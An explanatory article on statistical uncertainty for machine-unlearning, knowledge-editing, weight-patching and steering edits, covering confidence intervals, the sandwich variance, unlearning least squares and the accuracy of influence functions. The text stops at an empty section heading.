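# Uncertainty quantification for edited or unlearned model parameters

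## What an edit to a trained model is, and what can be uncertain about it

A machine-learning model such as a neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one unit of the network to the next. The rest are mainly biases, which are constants that a unit adds to its total. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the model's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. Developers sometimes have to change a trained model because a patient withdraws consent to the use of a record, a fact goes out of date, someone finds a fault, or the model's manner needs altering. Retraining from the start is the cleanest remedy but usually the most expensive, so some methods alter the trained model directly. Uncertainty quantification for such edits means stating how far the altered model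 may differ from what the editor intended, and how well the evidence supports that statement.

Most editing methods return one changed model with no measure of its error. We can call such a model a point edit, by analogy with a point estimate, the statistical term for a single best guess. The right measure of error depends partly on the kind of edit, and more on what someone wants to claim about it.

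### The kinds of edit

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, called the forget set. The remaining examples are the retained data. The usual standard of success is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retained data alone. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works, separates exact unlearning, which typically means doing that retraining, from approximate methods that fine-tune, prune or directly modify the existing weights. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for unlearning. One is to protect privacy or copyright, in which case the result should be indistinguishable from a model never trained on the forget set. The other is to correct bias due to outliers or contaminated records, in which case a trace of the forget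 set may remain, provided the estimate is accurate.

Knowledge editing changes weights so that a language model gives a new answer to a factual question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, set out the standard calculation. Let W be a weight matrix in one layer, k the vector that enters it when the model processes the question (the "key"), and v_old = Wk the vector that leaves it. The editor searches for a vector v_new that makes the desired answer likely, and then adds to W the matrix

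ΔW = (v_new − v_old)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. Multiplying ΔW by k gives exactly v_new − v_old, so the edited matrix sends this key to the new value. Among all matrices that do so, it disturbs the layer's outputs on ordinary text least, in mean square. The exactness holds for one vector only, and a paraphrase of the question produces a somewhat different key. In 1,000 separate edits to the language model Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, a common editor of this family, the edit succeeded on 98% of the original prompts and on 80% of the paraphrases.

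A weight patch repairs a fault by changing a few chosen parameters. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited small networks directly and removed all 16 detected flaws. The median repair changed three parameters, and some changed only the biases of one to three units, shifting the point at which those units switch on. Patches can be much larger. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites a case in which a model changed 131,072 of a small language model's 0.8 billion weights and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

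Steering looks different at first, since it leaves the stored weights alone. The operator adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output) in order to shift its behaviour. But a linear layer computes Wh + b from its input h, and if the operator adds m times a vector v, the result is

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv).

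Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Steering Works* that adding a steering vector to a layer is equivalent to changing the layer's bias. This holds only if the same vector is added at the same strength on every input. No single bias can reproduce steering that switches on only for certain words. Under that condition, a steered model is an edited model and raises the same questions of reliability.

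Despite its name, activation patching is a measurement that leaves the model unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during a run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two cases. The terminology has recently become more confusing because Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use that name for another measurement, in which they copy weights from a specialised model into its base model to find out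 which components carry a capability. A useful way to tell an edit from a measurement is to check whether anyone means to keep the changed model.

### Interval, coverage and standard error

Suppose a simple model has one parameter, the average of a hundred measurements, which is 5.0. Someone then withdraws ten measurements that average 8.0. Subtracting them lowers the total from 500 to 420, and dividing by 90 gives a new average of 4.67. Averaging the ninety remaining measurements from scratch gives the same number, so the edit has no error when judged as unlearning.

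The mean of 4.67 is still an estimate of the population mean, because another ninety measurements would have given a different average. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across such repeated samples. For a mean, it equals the standard deviation of the measurements divided by the square root of their number, so with a standard deviation of 1.5 it is 1.5/√90, or 0.16. Going about two standard errors to either side gives a 95% confidence interval, here from 4.36 to 4.98. The 95% describes the procedure. If many people each drew ninety measurements and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, and this share is called the coverage. If intervals labelled 95% have a coverage of only 80%, they are too narrow.

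All this assumes that the ninety are a random sample of the population. If the owner picked out the ten because they were high, the sample is missing the upper end of the population and the interval is too low, although the subtraction is still exact.

### Four sources of randomness

Only the data sample varied in that example. A neural network brings in three more sources: the training seed, the edit and the evaluation.

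The training seed stands for the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that these choices make the fitted model random even when the training data stay fixed. It also splits the spread from a bootstrap (refitting many times on resampled data) into a part due to data sampling and a part due to training, so the two can be separated, at least in principle.

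An edit adds its own randomness when the method subsamples the retained data, injects noise, or handles requests in the order they arrive. Order can matter a good deal. Liu, Zhu and colleagues sorted 4,000 factual edits by difficulty and applied them one at a time. With the editor AlphaEdit, the overall score after 1,500 edits was 82 in the original order and 55 with the hardest edits first. The two runs had made partly different edits by then, so the gap reflects the difficulty of the edits as well as their order. After all 4,000 edits, both runs had collapsed, with scores of 53 and 51. Sensitivity to order depends on the editor. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an update that handles one edit at a time but gives the same matrix as solving for all the edits so far jointly. The formula uses sums over the edits, so for fixed keys and values,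 order does not affect the result apart from rounding error.

Evaluation scores are random because they depend on a finite set of test questions and because many models sample their answers. On 500 questions, a score of 48.1% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the 40-point gain on MATH-500. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may have come from search rather than from understanding. If the search used the benchmark itself, the winning score is probably too high, and the standard error does not account for that bias.

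Experiments are needed to determine which source of uncertainty is largest, and researchers often vary the wrong one. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers from 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. For a deterministic method called SSD, accuracy on a forgotten class had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points between training seeds. Repeating the edit on the same trained model gave identical results each time, which someone who tested only one model might mistake for precision. Training seeds were not always the larger source of variation. With a method that assigns random labels to the forget set, accuracy on the retained data varied more between edits than between training runs, though both standard deviations were well under one percentage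 point.

Published error bars should therefore be labelled with what varied. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports a mean and standard deviation over three unlearning seeds, each with its own evaluation seed, and concludes from the small spread that the behaviour is a property of the method. That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports, because the three runs vary the edit and the evaluation but not the training of the original model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) handles a similar problem more carefully. Resampling the test questions holds the fitted models fixed, so the resulting interval covers variation in the questions but not between training runs, and the paper adds a separate term for the seeds to address this.

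Combining the spread from each source of randomness does not always give the total spread. *The FID Lottery* (2026) varied the initial weights, the data order and the training noise of an image generator one at a time. Combining the three spreads as if they were independent predicted a standard deviation of 0.50 in the quality score, but varying all three together gave 0.44.

### Four claims that need different evidence

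People say that an edit "worked" and mean at least four things by it.

An uncertainty statement may give a range for a parameter. Xie and colleagues define their target as the parameter that minimises the expected loss (the training error, averaged over the population) for the retained data. This differs from the retrained estimate, which minimises the loss on the retained examples available. In the averaging example, the target is the unknown population mean and the retrained estimate is 4.67. An interval for the target must account for uncertainty from sampling the data, and also for uncertainty from the edit when, as in their set-up, the method uses a random subsample of the retained data.

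Or they may mean that the edited model is close to a retrained one. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure this as the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on a test set, and require it to stay below a tolerance. Both models use the same retained data, so the comparison does not include uncertainty from sampling those data from a population. It does include uncertainty from the training seed, because retraining with a different seed gives a different model. The standard is therefore a distribution of retrained models, which is why unlearning certificates compare probabilities, within limits called epsilon and delta.

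The order in which a model learned its training data can also affect the result of unlearning. Yu and colleagues trained language models on the same four datasets in four different orders and then applied identical unlearning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, the log-probability of the targeted responses fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them in the first stage and by 2.9 when it had learned them in the last. They also proved, for a linear model, that two copies trained in different orders diverge exponentially as gradient ascent continues, so they cannot both stay near the same retrained model. The result covers methods that use only the forget set. Because the order of the stages is not drawn at random, running more seeds will not reveal this kind of error.

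The claim may instead concern how often a behaviour occurs, such as the share of prompts on which the model still gives the removed answer. Once the weights are final, that share is fixed for a given population of prompts, and the uncertainty comes only from evaluation. It can still be considerable for rare events. Of the 16 repairs to the clinical networks, 14 made no correct decision wrong among about 420,000 requests. A search through some 20 million further requests per repair found one such error in each of two of these repairs and none in the other 12.

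A low rate of the old behaviour is also weak evidence that an edited model is close to a retrained one. Zhang and colleagues unlearned one class of doctored images from a classifier, then let a recovery procedure move the weights a limited distance. After this, the models unlearned by gradient ascent and by influence functions (which give a first-order estimate of each example's effect) differed markedly from the retrained model, while the fine-tuned model did not.

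Finally, one can check whether the model's own confidence is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, answers with a stated probability of 90% should be correct nine times in ten. Checking this requires questions with known answers, so evaluation is again the main source of randomness. A high probability on the edited fact is not evidence by itself, because the editor chose v_new to make that answer probable.

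It matters whether a claim is about one finished model or the method that produced it. A hospital that installs an edited network is exposed only to that network's errors, while a researcher who recommends the method has to allow for the other trained models it will be applied to and the edits people will make.

| Claim | Randomness that counts for one finished model | Added when the claim is about the method |
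|---|---|---|
| A parameter lies in this range | Data sample; edit; training seed, unless the fit has a single solution | Nothing further: the interval already describes repetitions |
| The model is close to a retrained one | Training seed of the retrained models; evaluation | Data sample; training seed of the starting model; edit |
| A behaviour occurs this often | Evaluation | Data sample; training seed; edit |
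| The model's confidence is reliable | Evaluation | Data sample; training seed; edit |

### Why an interval on a single weight usually means nothing

Confidence intervals on individual weights, like those on regression coefficients, are problematic for an edited network because a network's function does not determine its weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the many transformations that change the parameters but not the function. The simplest one swaps two hidden units together with their connections.

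Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their weights, leaves the outputs unchanged. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units, each of which passes on a positive signal and turns a negative one into zero. If the first unit has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2, and the second has −1 and 3, the output is 2x when x is positive and −3x when x is negative. Swapping the units changes the incoming weight in the first position from 1 to −1, but every output stays the same. If training produces either arrangement equally often, an interval for each incoming weight centres on 0, and using those centres as the best estimate gives a network that outputs 0 for every x. With ten hidden units, there are 3,628,800 such orderings.

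Some of these transformations are continuous. For units of the kind just described, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even if a weight is 1 in one and 1,000 in the other. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow similar transformations in their attention layers, where an invertible matrix applied to one set of weights cancels against its inverse applied to another.

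Individual parameters can sometimes be interpreted directly. A linear regression with more independent observations than coefficients has a single solution, so intervals on its coefficients have their usual meaning. A report that a patch changed three particular biases is also meaningful, because the patched model keeps the original's arrangement of units. Separately trained networks have no such correspondence between their units unless someone constructs one. The probability of an answer, an error rate and the distance between two models' predictions are the same in every equivalent arrangement, so an interval for any of them keeps its meaning from one training run to the next.

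## Computing a confidence interval for parameters after data is removed

Confidence intervals on single parameters make sense in models such as linear regression, and fairly old statistical methods are enough to compute them after data is removed. The main tool is the influence function, which gives a way to remove data with little computation and a standard error for the result.

### From one example's weight to a removal

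Let θ̂ be the parameter vector that minimises the total loss on N training examples, and give example i a weight w_i, normally 1. Write g_i for the gradient of its loss, the vector of slopes with respect to the parameters. At the minimum the weighted slopes cancel:

Σ w_i g_i(θ̂) = 0.

If the weight of example j changes slightly, θ̂ has to move until the sum is zero again. Differentiating with respect to w_j gives the influence of example j on the fit:

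g_j + H (dθ̂/dw_j) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dw_j = −H⁻¹g_j.

Here H is the Hessian, the sum of the examples' matrices of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. *Saturation in G* (2026) gives the same formula for a general class of estimators, but with the average curvature instead of the sum.

Forgetting a set of examples takes their weights from 1 to 0. If the influences stayed constant along the way, the new estimate would be

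θ̂_new = θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σ g_j(θ̂), summing over the forget set.

This is the one-step removal update. It is more accurate when H is computed from the retained data only, because it is then a Newton step, which moves from θ̂ to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the retained loss.

The earlier example of a hundred measurements averaging 5.0 shows the difference. With half the squared distance as the loss, each gradient is 5.0 minus the measurement and each second derivative is 1. The ten withdrawn measurements average 8.0, so their gradients sum to −30. Dividing that sum by all 100 measurements moves the estimate to 4.70. The Newton step divides by the remaining 90 and moves it to 4.67, the exact answer. It is exact for any squared loss because the loss is a parabola. For other losses it leaves a linearisation error, which can be large in a deep network.

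### The sandwich variance

Now let θ* be the parameter that minimises the expected loss in the population. The same expansion, applied to all the examples at once, gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −A⁻¹ (1/N) Σ g_i(θ*),

where A is the average curvature. The estimation error is therefore close to an average of N independent terms, and its variance is

(1/N) A⁻¹BA⁻¹,

where B is the covariance matrix of the gradients. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. In practice they compute A and B from the data, at θ̂.

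For a single parameter, the squared standard error is the sum of the squared effects of removing each record. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) uses this connection. The scores that approximate the effect of dropping a few records also yield the usual standard error.

The confidence interval can be valid even if the linear model is not true. *Inference for Projection Parameters in Linear Regression* (Chang, Kuchibhotla and Rinaldo, 2023) targets the best linear approximation to the outcome, whatever the true relationship. The sandwich variance remains valid for this approximation as long as the number of features is modest compared with the number of records.

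### Why the old standard error no longer applies

After data is removed, the standard error from the original fit can be too large or too small, even if the estimate has been updated. Suppose the ten withdrawn measurements were all exactly 8.0 and the other ninety have a standard deviation of 1.5. The full hundred then have a standard deviation of 1.74, and removing the ten lowers the standard error from 0.174 to 0.158. If the ten had instead been ordinary measurements, the standard error would have risen from 0.150 to 0.158, only because the sample is smaller.

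*Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) describes the change-of-variance function, which measures the first of these effects. It gives the rate at which an estimator's variance changes when a little contamination enters the data at the value x. For a mean, it equals (x − μ)² − σ², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Because removing a record also shrinks the sample, it lowers the standard error only if the record lies more than about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean.

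Recomputing the sandwich variance on the retained data accounts for both effects but not for any error made by the edit. If the editor estimates the retained curvature from a subsample, the size of the correction depends on which records the subsample includes. If the method adds random noise to certify the removal, that noise adds another term to the variance.

### Unlearning least squares

Xie and colleagues work out that missing term for squared loss. The editor in their set-up has the original estimate θ̂_full, the forget set, and a random subsample of m of the N_r retained records. Their estimator, unlearning least squares (ULS), is

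θ̂_ULS = θ̂_full − (m/N_r)(X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹ X_fᵀ(y_f − X_f θ̂_full).

X̃ holds the features of the subsample, one row per record, and X_f and y_f hold the features and outcomes of the forget set. The last bracket contains the original model's errors on the forgotten records. The formula is the same Newton step as before, but it estimates the curvature of the retained data by scaling up the curvature of the subsample. If the subsample includes all the retained data, the result is exactly the retrained estimate.

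Let p be the number of parameters, ω the forgotten share of the data, and δ the distance between the parameters that best fit the forgotten and the retained populations. With high probability, the distance from θ̂_ULS to the target is at most a constant times

√(p/N_r) + ωδ√(p/m).

The first term (the "oracle" term) is the error that full retraining would have. The second is the error added by unlearning, which grows with the share of data forgotten and with how unusual that data was. In the simulation below, with a subsample of 2,000, the terms are 0.050 and 0.015, while a fresh fit to only those 2,000 records has a rate of 0.158. The constants are unknown, so only the relative sizes are meaningful. Xie and colleagues also prove that no method with the same three inputs can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, provided that ωδ is at most 1, at least half the data remain and p is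 not too large. If ωδ is far above 1, ULS can do worse than the fresh fit, so they offer a variant that adds the loss on the subsample to guard against this.

The interval comes from their Theorem 4.1. It covers one combination vᵀθ chosen in advance, which could be a single coefficient or, if v holds the features of a new case, the fitted value for that case. Each retained record contributes two noise terms:

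a_i = vᵀΣ⁻¹x_i ε_i

b_i = vᵀΣ⁻¹(x_i x_iᵀ − Σ)(θ_r − θ_p).

Σ is the average of xxᵀ for retained records, ε_i is the record's deviation from the best linear fit, and θ_r and θ_p are the population parameters for the retained data and for the full data. The term a_i is the record's ordinary influence on the estimate. The term b_i measures how far the record's features depart from the average curvature, multiplied by the gap that the edit has to close. To first order, the error of the edited estimate is

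(mean of a over all retained records) + (mean of b over all retained records) − (mean of b over the subsample).

The theorem shows that this error is approximately normal. The published variance formula is long, but if the records are identically distributed the products of a and b cancel, leaving

V = Var(a)/N_r + Var(b)(1/m − 1/N_r).

To estimate V, one replaces the two variances with averages of squared estimates of a and b over the subsample. The cross-products cancel in this estimate too, so the minus sign that b has in the paper's main text, but not in its proofs, doesn't affect the interval. The 95% interval is the edited value plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the estimate of V.

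The editor needs the subsample's features, but not its outcomes, to compute the new parameters with the ULS formula. The confidence interval does require the outcomes, because a includes ε, but estimating b requires only features and the two parameter vectors. Since the b part is the difference between the edited and the retrained estimate, an editor without the retained outcomes can still estimate how close the edited parameters probably are to the retrained ones, but not how close they are to the true ones.

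For a plain average, x is 1 for every record, so b is zero and the edit adds no error, as we found with the hundred measurements.

### Working the simulation by hand

The main simulation has 20,000 retained records, 1,000 forgotten ones, 50 features and a discrepancy δ of 2. The retained features are independent standard normal variables, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the interval is for the first coefficient.

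With these choices, a_i is the first feature times the noise, so its variance is 1. Full retraining would therefore have a standard error of 1/√20,000, or about 0.0071.

For b we need the gap θ_r − θ_p. Each coefficient is 2/√50 = 0.283 higher in the forgotten population than in the retained one, and the forget set is 1/21 of the data. Neighbouring features in the forget set have a correlation of 0.3, features two places apart 0.09, and so on. Because all the coefficients differ in the same direction, these correlations strengthen the forget set's pull on the original fit. For a feature in the middle of the row, the pull increases by a factor of 1 + 2(0.3 + 0.09 + …) = 1.86. Dividing by the covariance of the pooled data reduces this slightly, and the gap has a length of about 0.168, compared with 2/21, or about 0.095, if the forgotten features had also been independent.

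For normal features, the variance of b is the squared length of the gap plus the square of its first entry, about 0.029 here. With a 10% subsample,

V = 1/20,000 + 0.029 × (1/2,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.000063,

and the standard error is 0.0079. With a 30% subsample it is 0.0073. Xie and colleagues report averages of 0.0081 and 0.0073. The small difference at 10% probably comes from inverting a covariance matrix estimated from only 2,000 records, which with 50 features makes the inverse about 2.6% too large on average. Ignoring the correlation among the forgotten features would have given 0.0074 at 10%, which is clearly too low.

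Fitting a model to the subsample alone, without using the original model, gives standard errors of 0.0226 and 0.0130. At 10%, ULS is therefore about as precise as a new fit to nearly eight times as many records.

If someone treats the edited model as a retrained one and uses a standard error of 0.0071, the formula implies that a nominal 95% interval would cover the true value about 92% of the time at a 10% subsample. With 2,000 records forgotten instead of 1,000, coverage would fall to about 85%. Leaving the original model unedited is worse, because its first coefficient is off by about 0.019, more than twice the standard error.

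Over 1,000 repetitions per setting, the coverage of the ULS intervals was 0.935 with a 10% subsample, 0.957 with 20% and 0.960 with 30%. It stayed between 0.947 and 0.957 when the dimension or the discrepancy varied. Xie and colleagues describe the smallest subsample as slightly under-covered, but I would not read much into the shortfall. A coverage estimated from 1,000 repetitions has a standard error of 0.007, so 0.935 is about two standard errors below 0.95, which is not very surprising for the lowest of seven settings. With 2,000 forgotten records and the same 10% subsample, coverage was 0.954.

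### When the outcome decides which records go

The simulated forget set came from a different population, but nobody picked its records by looking at their outcomes. The medical example is different. Xie and colleagues took hospital episodes from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, and modelled the base-10 logarithm of the length of stay. They treated stays of more than 38 days as outliers and unlearned them, which meant forgetting 577 records and retaining 5,619. For the coefficient of having had at least one operative procedure, they report these 95% intervals:

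| Subsample | ULS | Subsample alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 ± 0.029 | 0.181 ± 0.078 |
| 20% | 0.163 ± 0.026 | 0.172 ± 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.159 ± 0.025 | 0.147 ± 0.044 |

Converted from logarithms, the interval 0.158 ± 0.029 means that stays with a procedure were 35% to 54% longer than stays without one. This comparison covers only stays of 38 days or less, not admissions in general. A hospital could not apply it directly to a new patient, because nobody knows at admission whether the stay will end within 38 days.

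Removing the long stays usually shrinks such a coefficient, because it removes more of the group with longer stays. Suppose that log stays are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and average 0.8 without a procedure and 1.0 with one, so the true difference is 0.20. Removing everything above 38 days (1.58 on the log scale) takes out 6% of the first group and 12% of the second, and the difference among the remaining stays is 0.15. An interval of 0.15 ± 0.029 does not contain the true difference, and with more data it would narrow around the same wrong value.

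*Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) treats this as a classical problem that needs its own estimators. Its method recovers the coefficients for the full population, but it assumes a linear relationship and normal noise. Whether those coefficients are wanted depends on why the data contain long stays. If the long stays are administrative errors, the hospital is right to exclude them, but a threshold on length alone cannot separate errors from real six-week stays.

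Selection can reduce coverage even when it doesn't change the quantity being estimated. For example, an analyst might estimate the mean of normal measurements with no outliers after discarding everything more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average, which removes about 5% of the data. The cut is symmetrical, so the mean being estimated is unchanged. But the remaining measurements are less spread out, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.89/√N. The actual standard error rises to 1.11/√N, because the analyst has discarded good data and the position of the cut depends on the sample. Nominal 95% intervals then cover the mean about 89% of the time. *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (2026) derives the same two effects for instrumental variables regression, where trimming by residual inflates the true variance and, without a correction, the estimate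 of the error variance is too low.

Chen and Bien (2017), in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*, use the term "detect-and-forget" for the usual practice of removing outliers and then computing intervals as if no data had been removed. They simulated regressions with 100 observations, five of them outliers, and removed observations by Cook's distance, which measures how much one record moves the fit. Over 2,000 repetitions, the ordinary intervals missed their nominal 95% coverage. They did well when an outlier was obvious, because the rule removed the same record regardless of the noise, but coverage worsened as the outlier became harder to distinguish from the other observations.

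The correction finds the range of outcomes for which the rule would have removed the same records, and computes the interval from a normal distribution restricted to that range. In the simulations, this restored 95% coverage but generally widened the intervals. It works only for rules that can be written as quadratic inequalities in the outcomes, which include Cook's distance but not removal by eye. The corrected interval is for the coefficient in the retained records, so if real outliers remain among them, it covers a coefficient that includes their effect.

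The UK Biobank interval probably loses little coverage if the target is the coefficient among stays of up to 38 days. The cutoff applies to length of stay, not to the residuals of the fit, and it would not move much in a new sample because it depends on the quartiles of thousands of records. Coverage of the coefficient for all admissions could be very poor.

Another problem is that Xie and colleagues chose the features by running the Lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors, on the full data, including the forget set. They also encoded the clinician's specialty using the outcomes. The long stays therefore helped to determine which coefficients the model has, and unlearning the least-squares fit does not undo that. The confidence interval does not account for the feature selection either.

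### How many features are too many

Theorem 4.1 requires p² to be small relative to the sizes of both the subsample and the forget set, because the normal approximation omits second-order terms. Relative to the standard error, these terms are of order p/√N_r in the retraining part and p/√min(m, N_f) in the edit part, where N_f is the size of the forget set. Most of the paper's examples do not comfortably meet this condition. The simulations in this table use a 20% subsample, and the real datasets use a 10% subsample.

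| Example | p² | Subsample | Forget set | Coverage of ULS interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10 features | 100 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.957 |
| Simulation, 50 features | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.957 |
| Simulation, 100 features | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.952 |
| UK Biobank, 16 features | 256 | about 560 | 577 | Unknown, since the true value is unknown |
| Yelp reviews, 1,500 features | 2,250,000 | about 12,900 | 38,569 | No intervals reported |

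With 100 features, p² is ten times the size of the forget set, yet coverage holds. It was still 0.942 with 2,000 records forgotten. The condition is sufficient for the proof, but coverage can hold in particular cases that don't meet it.

The analysis by Chang and colleagues suggests why the interval remains accurate in this simulation. In ordinary least squares, the second-order term that can shift the estimate is proportional to the covariance between a record's influence and the squared size of its features. This term can reach the order of p/n in a sample of n, which makes the interval unreliable when p² is no longer small relative to n. But the covariance is zero if the linear model is correct, so that the noise averages zero whatever the features are, and the simulation generates its retained data from such a model.

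The edit has a bias of its own, from inverting a noisy covariance matrix. For normal features, the expected overshoot is a fraction

(1 − m/N_r)(p + 1)/(m − p − 1)

of the gap being closed. With 100 features and a subsample of 4,000 this is 2.1%. The gap in the first coefficient is about 0.013, so the bias is about 0.0003, against a standard error of 0.0076. An error of that size has no visible effect on coverage.

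Real data offer less protection. The Yelp task predicts star ratings from the counts of 1,500 common words, after unlearning the shortest 10% and longest 10% of reviews. p² is about 174 times the subsample size, and there is no reason to expect ratings to be linear in word counts. The overshoot formula gives 12%, but this is only a rough guide because word counts are far from normally distributed. Chang and colleagues propose a bias correction for ordinary least squares that raises the permitted number of features from below n^(1/2) to below n^(2/3). For this subsample, n^(2/3) is about 550, so 1,500 features would still be too many.

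For Yelp, Xie and colleagues report only prediction error, and the error for ULS is close to that of the retrained model. This is useful evidence about predictions, but it doesn't test coverage, because an average over many reviews can hide errors in individual coefficients. Anyone who wants an interval for a single word's coefficient would do better to retrain, which took 0.44 seconds on this task, compared with 0.25 for ULS. The main advantage of ULS in a linear model is that it needs access to the features of only a tenth of the retained records and none of their outcomes.

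According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the wider field, most theory of unlearning concerns models with few parameters and convex losses, where every local minimum is global. The accuracy of most unlearning methods is still poorly understood.

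## Checking an influence-function update in a deep network

The Newton step was exact for the hundred measurements, but in a deep network it can end some distance from the retrained model, and the calculation does not reveal when this happens. Measuring the distance requires retraining in a few test cases and comparing each retrained model with the updated one.

### A case where the error is known

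Take a model with one parameter that predicts y as θx, and fit it by least squares. If e is the model's error on a record, that record's gradient is −xe. The exact change after removing a group is the sum of the group's gradients divided by the sum of x² over the retained records. The first-order update divides by the sum of x² over all the records instead. If the group holds a share s of that total, then

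first-order change = (1 − s) × exact change.

With s = 0.02, the update makes 98% of the required change, and with s = 0.5 it makes half. The Newton step is exact in both cases because it divides by the correct sum.

A group's share of the sum of squared inputs can be very different from its share of the records. If 100 records all have x = 1, any two of them contribute 2% of the sum. If two of the records have x = 7 instead, those two contribute 98 of 196, or half.

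*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) derives a similar factor for classifiers such as logistic regression when the group consists of copies of one example. The shortfall is large if few retained examples lie in the same direction as the removed ones. No single factor applies to a mixed group, and the paper includes artificial data on which the first-order and Newton predictions have opposite signs.

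### What breaks in a network

An influence function follows a single minimum, but a network's loss is not convex and has many minima, so retraining may end in a different one. The loss is also flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Training usually stops before the gradients cancel, so further training would change the model even with no data removed.

Damping makes the Hessian invertible by adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature h, it multiplies the step by h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.001, the step keeps 99.9% of its length where h is 1, half where h is 0.001, and 9% where h is 0.0001. Damping also shrinks a variance computed with the inverse Hessian.

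The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, so programs approximate the product of its inverse and a gradient without forming the matrix. Large forget sets still cause the error seen in the one-variable example, and the Newton correction needs a new inverse for each forget set.

### Early tests

Koh and colleagues tested group removals in logistic regression, where the loss is convex and none of the other problems arise. On each of five datasets, they removed 1,700 groups one at a time, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They built most groups from examples that were similar in some way, since removing a random group tends to leave the model almost unchanged. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small, often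 by a lot. Predictions from the Newton step were much closer to the actual effects.

A rank correlation measures only whether two lists are in the same order, so it would be 1 even if every prediction were half the true effect. Getting the order right is enough for finding the most important examples in a dataset, but an unlearning update has to move the parameters by the right amount.

Results for networks were worse. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a network small enough that they could compute its exact Hessian. The rank correlation between influence estimates and the effects of retraining was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Increasing the width of a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On images of handwritten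 digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network.

Each digit result comes from one test image and 40 training images, so its standard error is around 0.15. The gap between 0.87 and 0.22 is too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences in the paper could be noise. Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, three of the five networks had higher correlations without weight decay for the test image with the highest loss.

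On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the comparison itself may be at fault. Basu and colleagues trained the existing model for two more passes through the data with one image left out, rather than retraining from scratch. Two more passes with all the images lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. Removing a single image would probably change the loss by far less, so the extra training could have hidden its effect.

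Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five terms. They found that the estimates are often close to the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the model would respond to a change in an example's weight if it also had to stay close to its current parameters and predictions. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that influence functions predict the effect of brief fine-tuning on the altered loss, and that their accuracy fades as the fine-tuning continues.

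Both results suggest that influence functions are more useful for finding mislabelled or important examples than the early failures indicated. The results are less encouraging for unlearning, because a model that stays close to the original may still be far from a retrained one.

### Better inverse-Hessian products

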